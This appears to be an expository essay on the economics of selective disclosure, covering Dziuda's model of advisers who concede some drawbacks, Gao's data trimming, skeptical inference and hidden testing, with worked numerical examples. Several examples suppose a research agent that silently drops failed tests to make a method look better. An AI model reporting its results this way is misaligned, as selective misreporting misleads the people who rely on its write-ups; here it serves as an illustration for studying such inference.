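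A mistake about K, the number of results the agent has room to report, can mislead the reader even more. Suppose she knows that the agent ran ten tests, and she sees three successes. If the write-up had room for only three results, the probability that the method is good is 0.62. If it had room for four, the agent would have included a fourth success had there been one, so the other seven tests must have failed and the probability is 0.03.

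She therefore needs to know who set the limit. An examiner who asks for two answers out of three has fixed K herself, but an agent that decides how long its write-up should be has chosen to report only three results. Di Tillio and colleagues note that if the sender may submit as many results as he likes, unraveling returns and the receiver can behave as if she had seen the whole pool. A reader who knows that the agent ran ten tests and could have reported them all should therefore count the seven missing ones as failures, unless she has reason to think it left them out to save her time.

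## Volunteering unfavourable facts when the total is unknown

A financial adviser who earns a commission on a fund will often mention some of the fund's drawbacks, and advertisers do the same. Dziuda cites the case of dBase IV, a database program whose seller disclosed in an advertisement that it cost more than competing products and handled errors less well. If the receiver knows how many facts there are and space is limited, a sender with enough favourable facts to fill the space has no reason to make such admissions. Dziuda explains these admissions with a model in which only the sender knows how many facts there are, and the receiver is unsure whether the sender is honest.

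### An adviser who may be honest

Suppose an investor is choosing between a fund and its rival. There are R points in favour of the fund and L against it, all of them verifiable. The points matter equally, so the fund's quality is the share of points in its favour, R/(R + L). A fund with 50 points for it and 25 against has a quality of 0.67.

The adviser knows both numbers, while the investor knows neither, and the total could be anything up to 100. She may not know that some funds offer tax breaks, but she knows how likely each combination of R and L is. The model therefore does not cover a listener who has no idea that further points might exist.

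The adviser is a persuader who favours the fund with probability π. Otherwise he is honest and shows every point, though he cannot prove that he has. The investor buys if her estimate of the fund's quality reaches a threshold that depends on her tastes. The adviser does not know this threshold, so a persuader tries to make her estimate as high as possible.

In the equilibrium Dziuda focuses on, the adviser shows all R favourable points, because each one raises the estimate. He also shows some of the unfavourable ones.

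### Why a persuader concedes some points

Suppose persuaders showed only favourable points, and the investor sees 50 points for the fund and none against. An honest adviser would almost always report a drawback, so the investor concludes that this adviser is a persuader and estimates the fund's quality as the average for all funds with 50 favourable points. If the report had also listed one drawback, she would have known the adviser was honest and put the quality at 50/51, or about 0.98. Every persuader whose fund has a drawback would therefore want to mention one.

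Her estimate also cannot rise with every further drawback an adviser admits. If it did, persuaders would admit as many as they could, and only an adviser with no drawbacks to report would report none. Her estimate after such a report should then be 1, which no report with drawbacks could exceed.

Her estimate must therefore be the same for every number of drawbacks from zero up to some limit, λ. Only honest advisers admit more than λ drawbacks, and she takes their reports at face value. If λ is 18, a report with 50 points for the fund and 30 against gives an estimate of 50/80, or 0.63.

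In equilibrium, a persuader does no better by admitting ten drawbacks than by admitting none. Persuaders as a group must still admit some, because if they all stopped, admitting one would again be a sign of honesty and a persuader would gain by doing it.

### How large the concession can be

Two conditions determine the limit. The first concerns a report with exactly λ drawbacks. The investor's estimate after it must be R/(R + λ), which is its face value:

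- If her estimate were lower, persuaders would admit slightly more than λ drawbacks and pass for honest.
- Her estimate cannot be higher, because only advisers with at least λ drawbacks can send this report.

The second condition is that her estimate is right on average. It is the same for all reports with up to λ drawbacks, so it must equal the average quality of the funds behind them. Honest advisers with at most λ drawbacks send these reports, and so do all persuaders. This gives Dziuda's equation for the largest concession:

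R/(R + λ) = h × (average quality given R favourable and at most λ unfavourable points) + (1 − h) × (average quality given R favourable points)

Here h is the probability that the adviser is honest, given that he shows R favourable points and no more than λ unfavourable ones.

To work an example, suppose that every combination of R and L with a total of at most 100 is equally likely, and that the adviser has 50 favourable points. The number of drawbacks is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50. (Dziuda treats the numbers as continuous, so fractions of a point are allowed.) Write x for 1 + λ/50, so that the investor's estimate is 1/x. Averaging 50/(50 + L) over the possible values of L turns the equation into

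1/x = [π ln 2 + (1 − π) ln x] / [π + (1 − π)(x − 1)]

If half of advisers are persuaders, the right-hand side simplifies to ln(2x)/x. The equation then holds when ln(2x) = 1, so x is e/2, or about 1.36. Persuaders therefore concede up to about 18 points, and the investor's estimate is 2/e, or about 0.74. If a tenth of advisers are persuaders, x is about 1.2. They concede up to about 10 points, and her estimate is about 0.83.

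A persuader is more convincing, and volunteers fewer unfavourable facts, when persuaders are rare. Dziuda concludes that an adviser biased towards a stock few other advisers favour will be better at selling it. The investor is still better off on average with fewer persuaders, because she is more likely to meet an honest adviser.

The number of favourable points also matters a great deal. The next table keeps the share of persuaders at one half.

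| Favourable points shown | Most drawbacks a persuader admits | Investor's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 23 | 0.46 |
| 40 | 21 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 18 | 0.74 |
| 60 | 15 | 0.80 |
| 80 | 8 | 0.91 |

### Why the number conceded makes no difference

The investor ignores the drawbacks that the adviser admits, even though she knows they are real, because in equilibrium their number has two effects on her estimate of the fund that cancel exactly. If an adviser with 50 favourable points admits few drawbacks, he may have shown everything, in which case fewer drawbacks mean a better fund, or he may be hiding some, in which case fewer admitted drawbacks mean that he is hiding more.

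The table shows how this works when half of advisers are persuaders.

| Drawbacks admitted | Quality if he has shown everything | Actual drawbacks if he is hiding some | Quality if he is hiding some | Probability that he is hiding some | Investor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 40 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 30 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
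| 15 | 0.77 | 22 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.74 |

A naive investor takes the report as complete, so the second column also gives her estimate. If she sees 50 points for the fund and none against, she thinks it is perfect, and each drawback the adviser admits lowers her estimate. Her estimate matches a skeptical investor's only once the adviser has admitted 18 or more drawbacks.

In the table, a persuader with at most 18 drawbacks admits all of them, while one with more than 18 admits fewer the worse his fund is. An individual persuader has no particular reason to follow this pattern, since any number of admissions up to 18 has the same effect on the investor. But if too many persuaders admitted nothing, the investor's estimate after a report with no drawbacks would fall below 0.74, and some persuaders would do better to admit a few drawbacks.

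The game has infinitely many equilibria. In all of them, persuaders exaggerate but typically admit some drawbacks, and the investor's estimate after a report that a persuader might have sent depends only on the favourable points. In some, her estimate stays flat over a range of favourable points and then jumps, so she learns less. Dziuda shows that if concealing anything carries a small fixed penalty, such as guilt or a risk to the adviser's reputation, only one equilibrium remains. As the penalty shrinks to zero, this equilibrium approaches the one in the table. There, the estimate rises smoothly with the number of favourable points, and the investor learns as much as she can in any equilibrium of the original game.

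### Wrongly persuaded and wrongly skeptical

An investor who reasons correctly will still make two kinds of bad decision. If half of advisers are persuaders and she will buy only when her estimate is at least 0.7, an adviser needs at least about 45 favourable points to bring her estimate to that level.

A persuader with 50 points for the fund and 40 against can get her to buy by hiding most of the 40. She then estimates the fund's quality at 0.74, when it is actually 0.56. Of the persuaders with exactly 50 favourable points, 57% are selling a fund whose quality is below 0.7. An honest adviser would have prevented this mistake by showing her all 40 points against.

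She makes the opposite mistake with an adviser who has 40 points for the fund and 5 against. The fund's quality is 0.89, so she should buy, but she estimates it at only 0.66. Dziuda calls this a skeptic mistake. Everyone involved would like her to buy, including an honest adviser who cares only about her welfare, but he cannot show that he has left nothing out.

Excessive suspicion does not cause the second mistake. If she bought whenever she saw 40 favourable points and 5 drawbacks, persuaders with far worse funds would send the same report, and she would lose more on those funds than she gained on the good ones.

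### When the adviser could favour either side

So far the investor has known which way a persuader would lean. But she may not know which of two funds pays the adviser a commission, and the reader of a comparison of two drugs may not know which manufacturer paid for it. The same uncertainty made silence hard to interpret in the earlier example of the appraiser, who might have been working for either side. Dziuda finds that long reports largely solve this problem but short ones do not.

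Suppose that a third of advisers are honest, a third want to sell the fund and a third want to sell its rival, with every combination of points equally likely as before. An adviser who wants to sell the rival will concede at most about 23 points in favour of the fund, so an investor who sees 50 points for the fund and 10 against can rule him out. Her adviser is either honest or trying to sell the fund. In both cases he has disclosed all the favourable points, so her estimate is again 0.74.

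Suppose she sees 20 points for the fund and 5 against. Any of the three could have sent this report. An adviser who favours the fund may be hiding many drawbacks, and one who favours the rival may be hiding many advantages. Her estimate therefore stays at 0.5, where it was before he spoke, although the naive reading would give 0.8. It also stays at 0.5 for every other report with fewer than about 23 points on each side.

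*Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) describes a case where a decision maker is worse off for learning which way her adviser leans. The adviser has no information and so says nothing. If she doesn't know his lean, she treats his silence as fairly neutral. But if she knows he has an upward bias, she suspects he is hiding bad news and takes an action further from the best one.

### Knowing the total, and choosing a less informed adviser

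The investor is better off when she has a good idea of how many points there are. If she sees 50 favourable points and the total could be from 50 to 100, the quality lies between 0.5 and 1. If she knows the total is between 70 and 80, the quality lies between 0.63 and 0.71. An experienced investor therefore learns more than a beginner from the same report.

Dziuda proves this for any purchase threshold and any positive share of persuaders, under several conditions. The investor must know which way a persuader would lean. All levels of quality must be equally likely, whatever the total. The distribution of the total must be symmetric around half of its maximum, which is not true of the worked example because it makes large totals more likely than small ones. "Less uncertainty" means that this distribution becomes less spread out around the same average. In the limit where the investor knows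 the total exactly, she learns everything, as in Milgrom's model.

More surprisingly, she may prefer an adviser who knows less. Suppose a well-informed adviser knows between 40 and 100 points, while a less informed one knows between 40 and 50. Each shows her 35 favourable points. The less informed adviser can be hiding at most 15 drawbacks, so between 70% and 88% of the points he knows are favourable. For the well-informed adviser, the range is 35% to 88%.

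Against this, the less informed adviser's points may be a poor sample of the whole. Dziuda represents the loss with the formula

expected quality = ½ + (q − ½) × [1 − (1 − α)β]

where q is the favourable share of the points the adviser knows, α is the most he can know as a fraction of the maximum, and β, between 0 and 1, measures how much precision he loses by knowing less. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.4, an adviser whose points are 80% favourable should expect a quality of 74%. β is low if he has come across all the points and remembers them in roughly the right proportions. It is high if he stopped looking after finding a set number.

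An investor with no prior preference between the two funds prefers the less informed adviser when β is below a cutoff, which rises with the share of persuaders. She gains a great deal from an adviser's better information if he is honest, but little if he will probably hide much of it. Dziuda suggests that a newspaper with many reporters may have more room to slant the news than a small one that covers only the main stories, because readers of the small paper know roughly how much to expect.

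This result also depends on the investor knowing which way a persuader would lean. The favourable share of the points an adviser knows must be equally likely to take any value, however many he knows, and the distribution of the total must meet a technical condition. The result shows that a less informed adviser can be the better choice, but it is not a general reason to look for one.

Dziuda published a version of the 2006 working paper in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2011, and its abstract repeats the main findings. In every equilibrium, the biased expert gives arguments on both sides. His concessions do not influence the decision maker, and he persuades her only if he has enough favourable arguments. The 2011 abstract mentions neither comparative result, although the 2006 abstract included the one about less informed experts, so it is safest to treat both as results of the working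 paper.

### Points of unequal weight

The model depends heavily on the assumption that all points matter equally. Real drawbacks differ in importance, and a persuader can choose which ones to admit. If he concedes thirty trivial faults, an investor who only counts them will conclude that he is honest, even though he may still be hiding a serious one.

Favourable points vary in strength too. In the equilibrium described above, one more favourable point always raises the investor's estimate. But psychologists have found that a weak argument for a claim can make people believe the claim less, which they call the weak evidence effect. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, explain it with a model in which listeners take into account that the speaker wants to persuade them. If a listener expects a speaker to lead with his best argument and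 hears a weak one, she can infer that he has nothing better. An adviser with 50 favourable points of very different strengths might therefore do better to leave out the weakest.

Listeners may also react to the length of the list. *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (2025) reports that giving many arguments makes a communicator seem more expert but also more intent on persuading. This fits Dziuda's model only in part. A long list of favourable points reveals the adviser's lean when he could lean either way, but it should make the investor slightly less suspicious when she already knows his lean. In the worked example, if half of advisers are persuaders, a report with no drawbacks has an 83% chance of coming from a persuader if it has 23 favourable points and a 73% chance if it has 80.

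### The share of honest advisers

Persuaders admit drawbacks because some advisers are honest. If the investor knew that every adviser was a persuader, admitting a drawback could not be a sign of honesty, and persuaders could show all their favourable points and nothing else.

The share of honest advisers can be very small, though. As it approaches zero in the worked example, the largest concession rises to about 22 points and the investor's estimate falls to 0.69, the average quality of all funds with 50 favourable points. She still learns how many favourable points there are, because the adviser must prove each one. But when hardly any advisers are honest, she learns almost nothing about the drawbacks, even though persuaders admit more of them than they do when honest advisers are common.

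Honest advisers in the basic model are assumed to show everything, without considering how the investor will react. Dziuda also considers a benevolent adviser, who chooses his report to help the investor as much as possible, and finds that he behaves the same way. If his fund has many drawbacks, showing them all gives her the correct estimate. If it has few, he would like her estimate to be higher, but no report he could give would raise it.

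An admission is not enough to show that an adviser is trying to look honest, because admissions can have other causes. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that senders may systematically disclose unfavourable news because the receiver is uncertain about the senders' disclosure costs. In that model, only the sender knows his cost of disclosing, which can also be a benefit. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) describes Gao's result that a sender with a great many signals may disclose bad ones to make his evidence look like the typical evidence from a better state.

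In the laboratory, Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, found that senders disclosed more unfavourable information when they could disclose two attributes instead of one. They attributed the change to what the senders expected.

### Two-sided messages in practice

Researchers in marketing and psychology call a message two-sided if it includes points against the speaker's position. Dziuda notes that marketing studies usually find such messages more effective than one-sided ones, and that they make the source seem more truthful.

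Outside advertising, a message that raises opposing points and rebuts them tends to be more credible and more persuasive than a one-sided message. If it raises them without rebutting them, it is about as credible as a one-sided message but less persuasive. Two-sided advertisements generally make the advertiser more credible, but studies disagree about whether they make people more willing to buy.

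The model can explain how admitting drawbacks makes an adviser more credible without making him more persuasive. In the worked example where half of advisers are persuaders, the probability that the adviser is honest is 24% if he admits no drawbacks, 28% if he admits 15, and 100% if he admits more than 18. But the investor's estimate of the fund stays at 0.74 up to 18 drawbacks and then falls, so his admissions never make her more inclined to buy.

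The basic model cannot explain why a two-sided message would persuade better. Dziuda suggests that a small number of naive investors could explain it. Naive investors lower their estimate of the fund with every drawback the adviser admits, so persuaders would admit none unless skeptical investors raised their estimates in response. Suppose 5% of investors are naive and a persuader wants the highest average estimate. He will admit ten drawbacks only if skeptical investors then give the fund an estimate about 0.01 higher than if he had admitted none. In this version, two-sided messages persuade skeptical investors more often, but only because they persuade naive investors less.

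The model also leaves out rebuttal, which seems to matter most in the studies outside advertising. Each point in the model counts either for the fund or against it, and an adviser cannot weaken a drawback by answering it. An adviser who says that a fund has high fees but that its returns more than cover them arguably hasn't conceded anything.

Mayweg-Paus and Jucks (2017), in *Conflicting evidence or conflicting opinions*, tested the effect on trust with 150 university students, who read a discussion between two experts about children's use of computers. Readers judged the experts more favourably when both gave arguments for and against than when each argued for a single position. This fits the idea that conceding points makes an expert look honest. But readers may also have liked the experts who gave both sides because they seemed to be looking for common ground, which Dziuda's model does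 not include.

Dziuda cites experiments on mass communication in which two-sided messages worked better on people who initially disagreed with the speaker, and one-sided messages worked better on people who already agreed. People who had heard both sides were also harder to persuade later with arguments for the opposing view.

Dziuda conjectures that the model would produce both patterns if the investor knew a few of the points beforehand. An investor who has already heard about a fund's high fees expects an honest adviser to mention them, and will suspect one who doesn't of being a persuader. An investor who has heard only good things has less reason to expect drawbacks, so she is not troubled when the adviser mentions none. If the adviser has already mentioned the fees, the investor has some reason to think him honest, so hearing about them later from a competitor should change her mind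 less.

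## Hidden data and hidden experiments

Dziuda's investor counts the points for and against a fund. Readers of statistical evidence also look at proportions. A drug regulator, for instance, wants to know what share of treated patients recovered. A company with thousands of results can improve that share by dropping some failures, and the regulator may not know how many results the company started with. Gao (2023) works out how a sender trims a large dataset and how much a skeptical receiver can still learn from it in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*.

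### Trimming data to fit a better claim

Gao's sender has so much data that chance hardly matters. If a method succeeds 60% of the time, almost exactly 60% of his results are successes. He can drop any results but cannot add or alter them. The receiver knows what proportions each kind of method produces, but not how much data the sender has.

In one equilibrium, the sender claims either the true state or a better one, and shows a dataset with exactly the proportions that the claimed state would produce. Gao calls this an imitation strategy. The game has other equilibria, but none is better for the receiver.

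Suppose the research agent ran 700 tests of a method that succeeds 60% of the time, and got 420 successes and 280 failures. If it deletes 100 failures, it has 600 tests with a success rate of 70%. It cannot make a larger dataset with that rate, because it has already included every success.

The price of the better claim is therefore a smaller dataset. To pass for state k, a sender in state j needs r times as much data as a sender who really is in state k, where

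r = the largest value, over all outcomes, of (probability under k) / (probability under j)

Here the ratio is 0.7/0.6 for successes and 0.3/0.4 for failures, so r is 7/6. A more ambitious claim requires more data. Posing as a 90% method raises r to 1.5, so only about 467 of the 700 tests could be reported.

How much a report should persuade the reader depends on how many tests she thinks the agent could have run. Suppose the method succeeds either 70% of the time or at some lower rate that she knows, and she thinks the two equally likely. The agent may have run up to 1,000 tests. As in one of Gao's examples, the probability of each number of tests rises linearly to a peak at 500, then falls linearly to zero at 1,000. The table gives the probability that the method's success rate is 70%.

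| Tests reported, 70% of them successes | If the lower rate is 60% | If the lower rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 300 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 400 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| 500 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 700 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 800 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 900 | 1 | 1 |

Taken at face value, even the report of 200 tests would give a probability of about 0.99 in the first column. A report of 900 tests is conclusive because a 60% method would have needed 1,050 tests to produce it. A 30% method needs 7/3 times as much data to look like a 70% one, so a report based on it can never include more than 429 tests. This makes long reports more convincing and short ones more suspect. Gao proves that the receiver gains on average when states become harder to imitate.

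The trimmed data look exactly like the complete data from a better method, so the reader can suspect trimming only if she has some idea of how much data the agent should have. If she knew the exact number of tests, and the agent had room to report them all, she would learn the truth. Gao shows that the outcome approaches full disclosure as her uncertainty about the amount of data shrinks.

The sender's gains hurt others who disclose everything. An agent with a genuine 70% method and only 300 tests shows them all and gets a belief of 0.42. An agent with a 60% method and 933 tests can pose as one with a 70% method and 800 tests, and get a belief of 0.72.

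### Why some failures stay in

The agent that deleted 100 failures still shows 180 others. When there are only two kinds of result, these remaining failures don't affect the reader's belief, which depends on the number of successes. If the agent deleted them too, she would know that the data were incomplete and would think no better of the method. Dziuda's persuaders admit drawbacks because some advisers are honest, but Gao's sender can leave in bad results even when every sender is strategic.

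When there are more kinds of result, some errors can help. Gao gives the example of a rain-forecasting program whose quality may be high, medium or low.

| Outcome | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts dry weather, and it stays dry | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Forecasts rain, and it rains | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| Forecasts rain, but it stays dry | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Forecasts dry weather, but it rains | 10% | 5% | 10% |

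A seller with 900 forecasts from the low-quality program can select 600 that look like they came from the high-quality one. These include 60 days when the program failed to forecast rain. A medium-quality program makes this mistake less often, so its seller would need 1,200 forecasts to have 60 examples. If the seller of the low-quality program left out those 60 days, the buyer would have to allow for sellers of medium-quality programs with as few as 900 forecasts. When both have as much data as possible, the seller of the low-quality program gets a better response than the seller of the medium-quality one, because he needs fewer forecasts to imitate the best program.

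Sometimes a sender can cut data only from one end. Shaofei Jiang (2022), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, describes hedge funds that trade with their own money before they admit outside investors. Investors do not see when this trial period began, so a manager can leave out the early weeks, but he cannot pick good weeks from the middle. However long a record he shows, the trading might have begun earlier, so investors stay skeptical. Jiang finds that managers sometimes include poor early returns they could have cut. If every manager with a poor record showed nothing, investors would think so badly of those who showed nothing that a manager with a slightly poor record would rather show his.

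### Expecting more evidence

Suppose a second reader thinks the agent could have run up to 2,000 tests, most likely 1,000. She sees a report of 900 tests with a 70% success rate, and the alternative is a method that succeeds 60% of the time. The first reader was certain that the tested method was better, but the second gives that a probability of only 0.45.

Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, states the general rule. Take any two possible senders, t and t′, where t could pass for t′ by leaving something out. Let f and g be the probabilities that two receivers assign to the possible senders. The receiver with beliefs f expects more evidence than the one with beliefs g if, for every such pair,

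f(t) / f(t′) ≥ g(t) / g(t′)

One receiver expects more evidence than another if she thinks the sender with more to show is relatively more likely. Rappoport proves that she then responds no more favourably to any sender than the other receiver does, whatever her own preferences. The converse also holds if the two receivers consider the same senders possible. In that case, a receiver who is more skeptical in this sense must expect more evidence. The theorem concerns the equilibrium that is best for the receiver.

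The receiver should therefore discount the same report more heavily if they believe the sender has more evidence. If a small laboratory and a large company submit identical results, the regulator should discount the company's more, even if the company has hidden nothing. Rappoport uses the theorem to explain a finding by Shelton, Kim and Barak that jurors who know more about forensic science are less likely to convict on the same evidence. These jurors expect more evidence from the prosecution, so they infer more from missing evidence. A prosecutor would therefore prefer jurors who think little evidence is available.

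A reader who expects more evidence on average does not always have more reason to suspect that some is missing. Suppose one reader thinks that the agent ran one, two or three tests with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and another thinks 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The second reader expects more tests on average, 2.2 against 1.7. But if the report shows two tests, the first reader has more reason to suspect that a result is missing, because before reading it the first thought three tests were three times as likely as two, while the second thought three were half as likely as two.

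Hidden evidence is not always unfavorable to the sender. Rappoport imagines a prosecutor who may have one witness who saw the defendant commit the crime at about 8 am and another who saw him do it at about 11 am. Either witness alone would help the case, but together they ruin it. A prosecutor with both stays silent, and in Rappoport's example a prosecutor with only the first witness gets the same response as one with no evidence. The more evidence a juror expects a prosecutor to have, the more likely the juror thinks it is that a silent one has the helpful witness, and also that he has both. The theorem still holds because, among senders who get the same response, those with the least evidence are on average at least as good as the whole group.

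### When the sender decides how much to test

Often the sender also decides how much evidence to gather. If the receiver understands his incentives, she may be able to work out how many tests he ran and then correct for his selective reporting.

Suppose a method's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Before he starts testing, a developer chooses how many tests to run. His payoff is the reader's estimate of the success rate, minus 0.04 for each test. By Bayes' rule, her estimate after s successes in n tests is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

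If she can see how many tests he runs, her estimate will average 0.5 whatever number he chooses. He therefore runs none.

If the tests are hidden, she cannot keep expecting him to run none. If she did, he would secretly run one and show it only if it succeeded. That would raise her estimate from 0.5 to 0.67 half the time, an average gain of 0.083, which is more than the test costs.

Suppose she expects ten tests and counts any missing results as failures, so her estimate is (s + 1)/12. Each of the first ten tests has an even chance of adding 1/12, so it is worth 0.042 to him, just more than it costs. An eleventh is worth only 0.035, because if the first ten all succeed he has no failure to replace. He therefore runs ten, and hiding the failures gains him nothing. (There is also an equilibrium with nine.)

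The reader now learns every result, and her expected squared error falls from 0.083 to 0.014. The developer spends 0.40 on tests, but her estimate still averages 0.5, as it would if he could prove he had run none.

*Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (Henry, 2009) finds the same pattern. A biased sender whose research effort is hidden does more research than one whose effort is visible, discloses everything he finds, and ends up worse off. But the extra research can benefit society, so a law that forces him to disclose all his results can reduce welfare. In the example, such a law would remove the reader's suspicion, and the developer would go back to running no tests.

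The number of tests the reader expects depends on what a test costs. At a cost of 0.004, she would expect about 120 instead of ten. If she does not know the cost, she does not know how many results to expect, and the developer may again gain by hiding some. Henry also identifies cases where the sender withholds evidence, and these make mandatory disclosure more attractive.

The developer in the example fixes the number of tests in advance, but a sender may decide after each result whether to continue. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) studies a sender who tests this way in secret and then chooses which results to disclose.

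In Lou's example, a professor wants a pay rise. The dean initially believes there is a 0.2 probability that his research is good. She gives a small rise if the probability reaches 0.4 and a large one if it reaches 0.8. The small rise is worth 1 to the professor and the large one 1.2.

If the dean can see which tests he takes, he does best with a lenient one. Good research always passes it, and bad research passes three times in eight. A pass raises her probability that the research is good to exactly 0.4, and he gets a small rise half the time.

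After a pass, the professor would secretly run a second, conclusive test and show the result only if it was good, so the dean would suspect that a professor who showed only the first pass had failed the second test. He does better with a single stricter test, which bad research passes only once in sixteen times. A pass then raises the dean's probability that the research is good to 0.8, and he has no reason to test further. He gets a large rise a quarter of the time, so his average payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.3, while the dean learns more about his research.

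### When the sender decides what to learn

Hidden research can also leave the receiver worse informed. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) models a sender who can learn as much as he likes for free but can prove only some of what he learns.

Suppose an inventor wants money from an investor who thinks his invention has a 0.25 probability of working. His payoff is 0 if her probability stays below 0.4, 1 if it is at least 0.4 but below 0.8, and 3 if it is 0.8 or higher. A laboratory will certify the invention if his research gives it at least a 0.5 probability of working. He can show the certificate or say nothing.

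If the investor could watch the adviser's research, he would choose a study that left the probability at either 0 or 0.8. In secret, he cannot stick to this plan, because a weaker study that left it at 0 or 0.7 would earn the certificate more often and she could not tell the difference. He would keep weakening the study until it only just earned the certificate. She therefore correctly takes a certificate to mean a probability of 0.5 and silence to mean 0. She learns everything he found out, but he chose a study that reveals little. Both would be better off if she could watch.

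A stricter certificate can help them both. The table shows what happens if the laboratory sets a different standard. As before, the variance of the investor's belief measures how much she learns.

| Probability needed for a certificate | Chance that he earns it | Inventor's average payoff | Variance of her belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.063 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.138 |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.163 |
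| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.188 |

The inventor does best with a standard of 0.8, which gives him what he would get from open research. The investor does best if the inventor can prove success only when it is certain, because he then finds out whether the invention works and tells her. Escudé proves that, in his model, rules of this kind always lead the sender to learn and reveal the whole truth.

These results require the sender to have some proof that improves his position even on the most skeptical reading. A certificate that required a probability of at least 0.3 would not be enough, because the investor would read it as exactly 0.3 and still give him nothing. If no such proof exists, there is always an equilibrium without any research, and no other equilibrium is better for the sender.

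Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022), in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, consider a sender who pays for research and then pays a fee if he wants a third party to certify the result. His payoff rises in proportion to the receiver's estimate. In this setting, the receiver always does at least as well when the research is hidden as when she can observe it. If she can observe it, the sender does best to do no research, since it costs money and cannot raise her estimate on average. Hidden research tempts him to look for good news, and she benefits from what he finds.

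The receiver may also gain if certification carries a fee. If it were free, the receiver would take silence as a sign of bad results, so the sender would have to certify bad results as well as good ones. Research would then gain him nothing on average, so he would not do any. A moderate fee gives him another possible reason for silence, which makes research worthwhile.

For example, let quality be uniform between 0 and 1 and the fee be 0.1. As the cost of research approaches zero, the sender learns only whether quality is above 0.2 and gets a certificate if it is. The receiver's estimate is then 0.6 after a certificate and 0.1 after silence, and her expected squared error is 0.043. A fee of 0.25 would be best for her, because it moves the cutoff to 0.5 and reduces the error to 0.021. If research were free, there would also be equilibria where the sender learned the exact quality. Whitmeyer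 and Zhang prove that even a tiny research cost rules these out, and that as the cost vanishes the outcome approaches the least informative of the free-research equilibria.

### Announcing a rule in advance

Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017), in *Evidence Games*, show that under certain conditions a receiver gains nothing by committing in advance to how she will respond to each disclosure, for instance by promising to reward senders who admit bad news. The best rule she could commit to has the same outcome as the equilibrium where she waits and responds to what she sees.

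Their 2015 working paper illustrates this with another professor and dean. The dean wants to pay the professor what he is worth. With probability 0.5 the professor has no evidence and is worth 60. With probability 0.25 he has good evidence and is worth 90, and with probability 0.25 he has bad evidence and is worth 30. Without a rule, he shows good evidence and hides bad evidence. The dean pays 90 for good evidence and 50 for silence, which is the average value of a professor who says nothing.

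To get a professor to reveal bad evidence, she would have to promise him more for it than for silence. But professors with bad evidence are worth less than those with none, so she would be paying more to the professors who are worth less. If she paid 55 for bad evidence and 45 for silence, her average squared error on these professors would rise from 200 to 358.

The result has four conditions:

- The sender can show all his evidence or only part of it.
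- He always wants a higher reward, whatever he knows.
- The receiver has a best reward for each sender and does worse the further she is from it in either direction.
- The whole truth has a slight advantage: the sender tells it if he would gain nothing by hiding something, and there is a tiny chance that he tells it regardless.

A variation shows why the second condition matters. Suppose the professor either has no evidence and is worth 60, or has bad evidence and is worth 30, with equal probability. If he has bad evidence, he wants a salary as close as possible to 50, perhaps because higher pay would bring duties he dislikes. Without a rule, he hides the evidence and the dean pays 45 in both cases. But she could announce a salary of 35 for bad evidence and 65 for silence. Both are 15 away from 50, so he is willing to reveal the evidence, and her average squared error falls from 225 to 25.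 She has to commit to the rule, because once she knows which type he is, she would rather pay him what he is worth.

Hart and colleagues treat the sender's evidence as fixed. An announcement by the receiver may still help her if it changes what the sender records. Gao finds that more detailed records never make the receiver worse off, and recommends that she commit to accepting only the most detailed version.

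For instance, suppose the 60% method gives clear successes in 20% of tests and marginal ones in 40%, while the 70% method gives 35% of each. If reports must distinguish clear successes from marginal ones, an agent needs to run 1.75 times as many tests as are reported to make the 60% method look like the 70% one, instead of 7/6 times as many. The agent's 700 tests would then yield a convincing dataset of 400 tests instead of 600. If the receiver also requires senders to register their tests in advance, she knows how many results to expect.

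## Facts the receiver has never thought of

Receivers in the models so far knew what kinds of fact could be missing, or at least had some idea how many there were. Even Dziuda's investor, who may never have heard of tax breaks on funds, has a probability for each possible number of points. A receiver can know less than that. Take the bicycle helmet that a laboratory grades from 1 to 5 on impact protection, ventilation and durability, and suppose the seller does not show the durability grade. The buyer's response depends on what she is ignorant of:

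- If she knows that the laboratory tests durability but not how this helmet did, she notices the gap and counts the grade as 1.
- If she knows that the laboratory tests several things but not how many, she can't point to a missing grade, but she can lower her estimate to allow for grades the seller has probably left out.
- If it has never occurred to her that helmets wear out, she sees two grades, takes them for the full set and makes no allowance at all.

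Economists call this last condition unawareness, which is different from thinking something impossible. A buyer who is certain that helmets never wear out gives wear a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero. An unaware buyer has not assigned a probability at all. If a friend asks her how long the helmet will last, she may start to doubt its durability, although the friend has told her nothing about this helmet. *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) gives the example of a mathematician who hears of the Riemann hypothesis for the first time and may change his methods of proof without having learned whether the hypothesis is true.

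### What the missing grade costs the buyer

Suppose the helmet scores 4 for impact and 5 for ventilation, and a buyer values it at the total of its grades. A buyer who has not thought of durability assumes the helmet will last as long as most do, so in effect she gives its durability a 3. She would assume the worst about impact or ventilation if the seller hid the grade, so he shows both. He knows she has not thought of durability, so he mentions it only if its grade is 4 or 5.

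| Durability grade | True total, and an aware buyer's estimate | Unaware buyer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 |
| 2 | 11 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 13 | 13 |
| 5 | 14 | 14 |

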